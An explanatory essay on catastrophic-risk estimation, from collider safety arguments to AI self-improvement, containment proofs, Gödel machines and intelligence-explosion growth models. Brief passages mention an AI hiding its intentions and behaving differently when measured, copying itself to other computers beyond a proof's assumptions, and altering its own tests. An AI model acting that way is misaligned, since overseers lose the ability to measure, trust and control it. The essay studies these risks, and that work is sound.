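Colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They thought a collision might produce a black hole, or a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself. A collision might also shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing alive.

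The physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays already strike the Moon and other bodies with more energy than any collider can produce, and those bodies are still there. The comparison isn't exact, because debris from a cosmic ray flies away at high speed, while debris from a head-on collision can be slow enough to react with the matter around it. For RHIC, physicists therefore estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would create in open space and how many would end up inside stars. If strangelets were dangerous, more stars would explode than astronomers observe. The physicists concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

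Five years after RHIC began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in this reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if most planets were destroyed, observers could only find themselves on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion held up.

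In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined three arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. The collider would be dangerous only if all three failed. First, several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it didn't, black holes made by cosmic rays should already have damaged the Earth unless they could quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics also makes unlikely. Third, even if black holes could both persist and lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also consume certain dense stars, and astronomers can see that those stars have survived for a very long time.

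Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that such an estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues put this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can estimate only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall probability is

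P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the risk at one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.999 × 0.000000001 to the total risk, or just under one in a billion. The case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the risk in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so the total would still be about one in a million even if the report had claimed a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰.

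Assuming a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also count about 30 steps in the RHIC argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw.

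The harder number to estimate is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. In the RHIC case, the corrected argument gave a lower limit on the risk than the original, so a flaw doesn't always mean that the risk was understated. But nobody knows how often this is true. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk if it is flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good reason to assume it was that low.

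Independent arguments help a great deal. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose a second, independent argument reaches the same conclusion and also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the risk in that case is still one in a thousand, the overall risk falls to about two in a billion. However, this works only if the arguments don't share an assumption that could make both wrong.

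The formula matters only when there is a specific reason for concern. One objection is that it would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out.

### What AI researchers have taken from these cases

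In a 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky used the Chicago pile to argue that steady work can have sudden results. Fermi's group added bricks at an even pace, but a pile with k (the average number of further fissions each fission triggers) of 0.9994 behaves very differently from one with k of 1.0006. Self-improvement might cross a similar threshold once each improvement triggers, on average, slightly more than one further improvement (Burtsev's recursive reproduction number expresses the same idea). The pile is also somewhat reassuring in a way Yudkowsky's argument leaves out, because the physicists had seen the critical point coming for days, and just above it the reaction took a minute to double.

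In 2025 Tegmark and his colleagues called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a very powerful system. They named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work. According to a much-repeated story, Compton would accept no more than about three chances in a million that the first bomb test would destroy the world. There are reasons to doubt the story, and LA-602 contains no such probability. It based its case for safety on comparing energy gained with energy lost, and AI companies have no comparable quantities to calculate with.

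It is also unclear what evidence could support a probability of an AI disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers often have to use rough expert estimates. That justifies acting on a rough estimate, but the estimate is still a judgement. The paper also notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If an argument puts the risk at 10 per cent, a small chance that the argument is flawed barely changes the total. The same chance matters much more when a company claims that the risk is negligible.

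Fermi could extrapolate from a small pile to a large one because a tested law connected them. Neutrons behaved the same way at layer 20 and at layer 57, and he knew from theory which quantity would reach zero and what would happen when it did. AI researchers can plot test scores as models grow, but they have no tested law for predicting the score at which a model could take over. A model that hides its intentions might also change its behaviour while being measured, which uranium doesn't do. Until someone finds such a law, any argument that a powerful system is safe has a substantial chance of being flawed. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, P(X|not A), which nobody knows how to estimate.

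## Could a safe running time be calculated for a given algorithm?

The reader in 2012 who wanted theory to set the limits of each experiment had running time in mind. The reader thought researchers could study a program's constraints, just as they can study how shortages of time, money and health constrain people who try to improve themselves. If an analysis of its source code proved that a program needs at least 35 minutes to surpass its author on a particular computer, the author could safely run it on that computer for half an hour. The reader admitted that "safely" was relative, because a program just below the author's level could still hurt someone, as the author could.

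The commenter who had compared such tests to walking through a minefield doubted that anyone could work out the 35 minutes. Thousands of people have lived as long as Michelangelo, with similar resources, and achieved far less. An average self-improving program might likewise achieve little in half an hour, and an exceptional one a great deal, and nobody would know how common exceptional programs were before running some. Progress also comes in jumps. Children learn other things faster once they can read, but not a little faster with each letter they learn. Given an estimate of 35 minutes, the commenter would run the program for one minute at most and then study the results, though even that would work only while people could still understand them.

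The commenter also objected that nobody had defined the scale a program was supposed to climb. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a definition that avoids ranking minds. A system has positive "recursive gain" if it helps build a successor that needs less effort than it did to make a similar-sized improvement, or that makes a larger improvement with the same resources. This definition is clear enough to make recursive gain measurable, but measuring it requires running the successor.

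The reader conceded that no running time would be safe if engineers knew only what the average program does, but considered this an engineering problem and saw no reason it should stay unsolved.

### A minimum and an average

Suppose the time that a certain kind of program takes to become dangerous has a median of 35 minutes and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1, about two thirds of the programs become dangerous between 13 and 95 minutes. The table gives the chance that a program becomes dangerous during a run, for that standard deviation and for a larger one.

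| Length of run | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 44% | 47% |
| 10 minutes | 11% | 27% |
| 1 minute | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 27 |
| 18 seconds | 1 in a million | 1 in 115 |

Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk could therefore run the program for about 18 seconds. With the wider spread, the same risk allows about a sixth of a second. The safe running time depends heavily on the spread, which engineers would have trouble determining. To check a one-in-a-million chance directly, they would need millions of runs, and a few of those would probably cross the line.

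A proven minimum of 35 minutes would be far more useful, because then no program, however exceptional, could cross the threshold in a 30-minute run. Engineers wouldn't need to know the true time, just as the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere didn't need to know the true fusion rate. The risk would be that the proof's assumptions are wrong, for example if it assumes the program runs on one computer and the program copies itself to a thousand others.

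### What undecidability rules out

Some mathematical results seem to show that nobody could find such a proof. The oldest concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program will ever surpass its author seems to be such a question.

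Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply the same reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether running it would hurt people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful if T stops and harmless if T runs forever, so the checker could be used to find out whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and has at least one harmful action available, and they conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

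This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a program stops after printing one word. A cautious checker could also refuse every program it couldn't prove safe. It would refuse some harmless programs, which the definition of containment used by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't allow, but an engineer who wanted to avoid a catastrophe could accept that. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, while a superintelligence would have to deal with the whole state of the world. That is a good reason to expect proofs to be difficult, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

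With a deadline, the question becomes decidable in principle. If a program's inputs are known, engineers can find out whether it will cross a precisely defined line within 30 minutes by simulating 30 minutes of its operation. But that simulation is the experiment they were trying to avoid. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can predict the result of a fixed number of steps much faster than by carrying them out, so a shortcut has to exploit something special about the program.

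A program's size is little help in predicting its running time. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a list of states. One machine with five working states runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping, and another with six, discovered in 2010, runs for more than 10^36534. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, it was still unknown whether about 40 five-state machines ever stop. An online collaboration settled those cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, so people can sometimes solve hard cases one by one even when no general method exists.

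### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It works as follows:

1. The designers supply an ordinary program for acting in the world and a utility function, which is a formula for success. They also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the costs of computing and whatever they know about the surroundings.
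2. While the ordinary program runs, a proof searcher tries out short programs that write candidate rewrites and proofs about them. The instructions for extending a proof can add only axioms, valid inferences and facts read from the machine's own memory.
3. A checking instruction looks at the last line of each proof. The line must state that switching to the rewrite at a certain time gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
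4. If it does, and that time hasn't passed, the machine switches to the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 covers every better rewrite the search might find later. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain now if waiting would bring a larger one, at least as far as can be proved from its axioms. Schmidhuber proves this assuming the axioms are consistent.

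None of this predicts when the first rewrite will happen. In some settings, the proof that a rewrite would help is short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine begins with a long preparation phase but could earn its reward simply by pressing a lever, so it can quickly prove that it should stop preparing. In other settings, no proof exists. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore an improvement if it can't prove the benefit. Schmidhuber doesn't see Rice's theorem as an obstacle, because it concerns infinitely many possible inputs and a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events.

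The first rewrite might double the speed of one subroutine or replace the whole program. An observer could see no change for a long time and then a very large one, as the commenter feared. The proof also defines benefit by the machine's own utility function. The machine can change that function only if the new one is better by the old one's standards, which protects the original goal whether or not it is safe.

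### Guarantees that point the wrong way

Some search methods do have time limits. Leonid Levin's universal search applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs in parallel and gives each l-bit program a 2^−l share of the computing time. If an l-bit program solves the problem, the search finishes within 2^l times the time that program needs to run and have its answer checked. For a 100-bit program that takes one second, this limit is about three trillion times the age of the universe.

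Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed the large multiplier. His algorithm spends 10 per cent of its time listing proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, 10 per cent calculating those times, and 80 per cent running the program that currently looks fastest. For any program p that provably solves the problem, with a proven time limit t(x) on input x, the algorithm takes at most

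5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c.

The constants d and c don't depend on the input, so for large enough inputs the algorithm takes at most about five times as long as p, provided t(x) is quick to calculate. But c grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 typed characters, c is more than 10^302 steps by Hutter's formula.

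These numbers don't establish a safe running time, because they are upper limits on how long a search can take, and a safe running time has to be a lower limit on how soon it could succeed. A search that must finish within a trillion years might finish within hours. Schmidhuber also designed his machine so that it could rewrite its own searcher to remove the huge constants, if it found a proof that this would help.

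Lower limits are harder to prove. We can often count the steps a fixed program needs, but a self-improving program may replace its methods with faster ones, so the limit has to hold for every method it might discover. Nobody knows the fastest possible method even for multiplying two square tables of numbers. With n rows and columns, the usual method takes about 2n³ steps, and Hutter cites another whose number of steps grows as n^2.81, but it is unknown whether any method needs only about n² log n. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program.

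### A model with a calculable time

A small mathematical model by Wenyi Wang (not the Pei Wang of the 2012 dialogue) comes closer to calculating a safe running time. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (2018) describes a finite set of programs that write other programs. Each program has a fixed probability of writing each member of the set. The system runs its current program and switches to the newly written one if that has a better score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program.

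His example has four programs, and P1 is the best. The first three columns of the table come from his example, and the last two are new calculations.

| Program | What it writes | Expected steps to P1 | Fewest possible steps | Chance of reaching P1 in the fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | P1 75%, P3 25% | 1.33 | 1 | 75% |
| P3 | each program 25% | 2.67 | 1 | 25% |
| P4 | P2 58%, P4 42% | 3.06 | 2 | 44% |

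P4 can't write P1 directly, so its score includes the steps needed to write P2 first. P4 takes an average of 1/0.58, or about 1.72, steps to write P2, and P2 takes another 1.33 to write P1.

Suppose that P1 is dangerous. Starting from P4, one step is safe, because no single step leads to P1. Two steps have a 44 per cent chance of reaching it, even though the expected time is more than three steps. Starting from P3, even one step could reach it. The safe running time depends on which programs can write which others, and can't be worked out from the expected time alone.

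Wang also simulated sets of up to about a million programs. The expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the size of the set, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. Improvement was fast because the system already had the correct scores. Wang points out that calculating those scores took longer than examining every program to find the best one. Engineers who had to calculate scores for real programs would need to know all about the dangerous ones before they could say how long the others could safely run.

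### Can a program vouch for its successor?

A time limit proved for one program also has to hold for whatever that program turns into. One solution is for each version to prove that the next is safe before switching it on. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. A system that could prove that all its own proofs are correct could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1 is true", and therefore 0 = 1, which is false. A consistent system can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove that its own proofs are always correct.

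Suppose a program A is building a cleverer program B that takes an action only after proving it safe. If A could predict every action B will take, B would add nothing, so A needs a general guarantee that whatever B proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem rules out that guarantee if B uses the same axioms as A. A can have the guarantee if B's axioms are weaker, but B must then build a C with weaker axioms still, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff discussed this problem in 2013, and researchers call it the Löbian obstacle.

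Two papers propose partial ways around it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests restricting which parts of a machine's source code it can rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of reasoning. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they handle statements about themselves, and constructs two alternatives that avoid Löb's theorem.

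Another way is to replace proof with probability, since Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. If the agent chooses all its future behaviour in one calculation, and its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks, it never expects to do better by modifying itself. But no real agent could plan everything at once. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, their first result also assumes that the agent's separate decisions fit together well. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it nearly assumes the trust they wanted to explain, and then look for weaker ones.

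The obstacle from Löb's theorem matters when safety depends on what later versions will judge to be safe. It doesn't affect a limit on running time, because a computer can perform only so many operations in half an hour, whatever program it runs.

### How much of this applies to neural networks?

The 2012 proposal assumed that source code reveals what a program can do, but a neural network's source code mostly doesn't. The code that trains a language model describes how to multiply large tables of numbers and adjust them. The model's abilities depend on the values that billions of these numbers take during training, and those values depend on the data, so the same code can produce a weak model or a strong one.

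A self-improving AI's running time is easier to predict than its capability. Engineers can estimate before a training run how many operations it will perform, and they decide when it stops. They can't derive from the code how capable the model will be when training ends, so they have to extrapolate from earlier models with fitted growth equations, which give something closer to an average than a proven minimum.

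Proofs remain practical for the ordinary software around a model. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that every change a system makes to itself should come with a proof. A language model may write both the change and the proof without having to be trusted, because a small separate program checks the proof. Amin's prototype is a programming language that can alter its own rules. It accepts a change that makes (2 3 4) mean 2 × 3 × 4, because everything that worked before still gives the same result. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer. The system can also change the rules for accepting changes, but only if a checker one level up approves. In principle, the proofs could be required to show that a change respects a limit on running time or on access to other computers, but the prototype proves only that old programs keep working.

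For the parts that a system learns, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's rule that a change needs justification but accepts strong test evidence instead of proof. The system first settles on a candidate change, then compares the changed version with the current one on fresh test questions. Each test uses up part of an error budget. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the first test is allowed a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a useless change, the second 0.83 per cent and the third 0.42 per cent. However many tests follow, the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below 5 per cent. The system mustn't be able to alter the tests or the budget.

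Confirming an improvement can take a lot of test questions. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 236,000 paired questions are enough to give a true gain of one percentage point a 90 per cent chance of passing the first test. For the tenth test, the number is about 368,000. Other tests may need fewer. Wu and colleagues also say that their method doesn't guarantee any improvement, so it can't be used to predict when one will happen.

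Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, allow some bad changes so that fewer good ones are rejected. They prove a limit on the expected share of accepted changes that lower performance by more than a chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that reusing test questions inflates scores by no more than a stated amount. They tested the method on reading and programming problems, with language-model agents that rewrote their own instructions, memory and tools. When an agent kept every change that raised its score, 45.59 per cent of the accepted changes made the agent worse. With the new method the figure was 2.78 per cent, and the agents still gained about 25 percentage points on average.

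Both statistical methods protect against changes that make the system worse at its tests. The 2012 proposal was meant to protect against changes that make it too capable, and both methods would easily accept such changes. Engineers could reverse the test and reject any candidate unless the evidence showed that its ability was still below a chosen level. The same statistics would work, but the tests would have to measure the dangerous ability, and the engineers would have to run the candidate to test it.

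## What determines how long self-improvement takes?

A safe running time depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next one. Yudkowsky made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013. He proposed that people state their views on the intelligence explosion as curves showing the return on each further investment in thinking. Evidence from human evolution, computer chips or chess programs could then rule out some of the curves. He left the curves as an open problem.

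Most recent work starts from a family of curves that economists already used to model the growth of technology. These curves have one main unknown, and a small change in it can move a predicted date by years.

### The growth model

Self-improvement can slow down even while the AI workforce keeps doubling, because improvements get harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory whose computers never change. The laboratory starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months.

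Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers grows by half each time, every doubling is shorter than the last, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

In general terms, let R be the total research effort so far and S the efficiency of the software, with both starting at 1. The model assumes that

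S = R^r,

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times S doubles when R doubles once. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of them at work is proportional to S. With a suitable unit of time, new effort arrives at the rate

dR/dt = S = R^r.

For any r other than 1, the solution is R^(1−r) = 1 + (1 − r)t. When r is below 1, R keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate. When r is exactly 1, R = e^t, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, R becomes infinite at t = 1/(r − 1), where the right-hand side reaches zero. (In this fully automated case, r corresponds to Burtsev's recursive reproduction number.) In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that anyone working on such models takes the infinity literally. The model must have stopped describing reality by that date.

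The same equations give the length of each doubling. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are at work by then, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
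|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long as the last | 128 years | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1 | the same time | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4 days | 10 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. The date it reaches that level differs by four and a half years depending on whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. But after the first two doublings, the two cases are less than a month apart, so an observer would have little early evidence of which one was happening.

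Progress can be fast even when r is below 1, because the first few doublings may be quick. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times as capable in under a year. They guess, very roughly, that leading AI systems were already gaining that much in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. In this case, the gain would come from software alone and start from systems that can already do all of AI research.

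### The starting pace

Every total in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling, which does not depend on r. Eth and Davidson estimate that length from recent progress and the size of the AI workforce. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (range 5 to 14 months). The price of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, partly because chips got cheaper and sellers cut their margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of six months for software efficiency.

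They expect full automation to shorten this to perhaps one or two months, because training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. The chips that train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and within a few years many millions. But the first systems able to do the whole job might work very slowly. If each copy needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second of thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

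People or AI systems working at the same time also duplicate each other's results, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their combined effort. If it raises that effort by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and r = 1.2, each doubling takes 2 per cent longer than the last instead of 11 per cent less time, and ten doublings take 33 months instead of 19. When r is estimated by comparing software progress with the growth in the number of researchers, it already includes this loss, which shouldn't be subtracted again.

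Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* has four main inputs: the initial speed-up, r, the returns to parallel labour, and the distance to the limits of software. The distance to the limits matters because r cannot stay above 1 forever. Once software is as efficient as it can be on a given stock of chips, further research achieves nothing and r is zero. Nobody knows how far above the first fully automated researchers that limit lies.

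### Where the estimates of r come from

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any of the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with that of human research effort. If the total effort in a field doubles every two years and its software efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software. Eth and Davidson collect its central estimates and add their own for algorithms in general.

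| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure gets the most attention because it concerns neural networks and comes with a range. Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch's preliminary internal estimate of r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

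The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives 4, but comparing how often each one doubles, as the definition of r requires, gives about 3.6. Very few of those programmers and graduates were inventing algorithms, so the relevant effort may have grown at a very different rate from 7 per cent.

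Headcount is an unreliable measure of research effort in image recognition too. Thousands of people joined the field in those years, and if they were less productive than earlier researchers, real effort grew more slowly than headcount and the true r is higher. If they had better tools and worked for richer companies, the true r may be lower. The range of 0.8 to 2.4 doesn't account for these errors. Epoch also measured the compute needed to train a system, but the growth model needs the compute used to run one, since that determines how many AI researchers the chips can run.

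*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They put a lot of probability on values above 1, but they range from below 1 to above it, and the measures of research input and output are very imperfect. The paper proposes running experiments to address this. More papers like the existing ones may not help much, because they share data. For example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates as Eth and Davidson, so agreement between the two is weak confirmation.

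Eth and Davidson then raise the figures. They think r could double because gains from better training methods multiply with gains from faster-running models and from improvements made after training, such as better instructions and tools. New abilities, which measures of efficiency miss, could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for the current r is therefore about 1 to 4. The 1.4 is measured, but most of the rest is judgement.

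### Can researchers replace computing power?

The historical estimates of r attribute all of the progress to the growing number of AI researchers, but the computing power used for experiments was growing too. If much of the progress came from the added computing power, r would be lower in a laboratory whose chips stay the same. Eth and Davidson allow for this by cutting their range for r to about 0.5 to 2. If r stayed constant and the first doubling took three months, a thousandfold gain would take 256 years with an r of 0.5 and ten months with an r of 2.

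Fixed hardware might not hold AI researchers back, because more efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A huge workforce could also plan experiments more carefully, fix bugs beforehand and stop each run as soon as the result is clear.

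They also give a reason to expect the opposite. Each increase in computing power let researchers try methods at a new scale, where they quickly made the easy discoveries. With a fixed set of chips, there would be no new scale to try, and the easy discoveries might run out.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. Suppose a simple production formula gives labour and computing power equal weight in research, and a company gets 100 times as much labour with the same chips. With an elasticity of 2, research becomes about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes only 1.98 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could not more than double its speed. At this lower elasticity, expanding the AI workforce soon adds almost nothing. Each doubling of S then takes longer than the last, however high r is, unless better software also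 reduces the computing power that experiments need.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite results. In the first, labour and computing power are substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could make up for scarce chips. In the second, they are complements, so the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute.

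The two fits give different results because they measure computing power differently. The first counts every calculation equally. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought much more of it per researcher, as one would expect if computing can replace people. The second fit counts how many experiments close to the size of the best current model a company can afford, on the assumption that only experiments of that size are informative. Models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of relying more on researchers, as one would expect if the two are complements.

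Ten years of data from four companies can't settle which count is right. All four were hiring and buying chips at the same time, so the records contain hardly any cases of the situation the model describes, in which labour shoots up while computing power stays fixed. The dispute comes down to how often methods that work in small models fail in large ones, which someone could test. If such failures are rare, efficiency gains will keep reducing the computing power that research needs, and the first fit is the better guide. If they are common, AI researchers will have to wait for more chips.

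### The delay between one model and the next

A better method can't help with research until it has gone into a new AI model, which takes time to train and test. The growth model leaves out this delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is mainly about the delay, which Ord calls the generation time.

Ord begins with the usual continuous models, in which the rate of growth is a function f of the present level A. Economists usually choose a power of A, as in the growth model above, where the power is 2 − 1/r. With a power above 1, growth is faster than exponential and A becomes infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that with some other functions, growth can be faster than exponential without A becoming infinite in finite time. The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends on each small step upwards, or the integral of 1/f(A), and for these functions that sum is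 infinite.

Ord's example is f(A) = A log A. This could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rises in proportion to log A. A then grows as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord reserves the term "singular" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

In the continuous models, growth of the in-between kind needs a very particular f, but with a delay it becomes the normal case. If every cycle takes at least a month, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't be infinite by then, however large the gains are. Ord proves that singular growth requires the delays to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, and A to rise without limit as the cycles go on. For example, delays of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but delays of 1, 1/2, 1/3,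 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, and their total is infinite.

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a process in which computer speed becomes infinite in a finite time. If speeds double in two years and computers do the research on faster computers, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so the speed is infinite after four years. Eth and Davidson apply a milder version of this idea to training runs, which can last for months. If researchers find a method that is 30 times as efficient, they might use part of the gain to train the next model three times as fast and the rest to make it bigger. Eth and Davidson argue that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last.

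Ord thinks this stops working at some minimum delay. Feedback loops in AI take from seconds, for an agent's scaffold, to decades, for a new kind of chip-making machine, and the fastest loops soon stop producing gains.

He sketches how an explosion might then unfold. At first people do the research, and progress is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the delay shrinks and growth speeds up. Once the delay reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, at a much faster machine pace, until it levels off. It may level off far below the limits of intelligence, for example because neural networks are a poor design or because the training data lack what the system needs to learn.

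In the growth model with r = 2, a thousandfold gain takes 10 months if every discovery helps at once. Suppose instead that research starts at the same pace and never pauses, but the AI researchers improve only when a new model comes out. This delay stops growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it only postpones the danger. The thousandfold gain takes about 13 months with a new model every month, between 16 and 17 months with one every three months, and 28 months with one a year.

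Ord's distinction between singular and non-singular growth is a poor guide to risk, as two of his own examples show. In the first, each cycle multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth cycle takes 1/n as long as the first. In the second, the nth cycle adds 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first. Only the second is singular. Suppose A starts at 1 and the first cycle takes a year. In the non-singular process, A passes 2,000 in less than two years and has more than 600 digits a few months later. In the singular process, A takes 50 years to reach about 70 and about 100 years to reach infinity. Ord warns that even a tenfold increase in the speed of AI progress would fit a decade of progress into each year, with many of the same dangers.

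Ord concludes that whether growth is singular depends on f at every level, including levels that no system has reached. Nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited range unless they assume the shape of the curve. An index that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third is growing faster than exponentially, but a curve like e^(0.05t²) would also produce this pattern, and that curve is finite at every date. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their development-cycle delays, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

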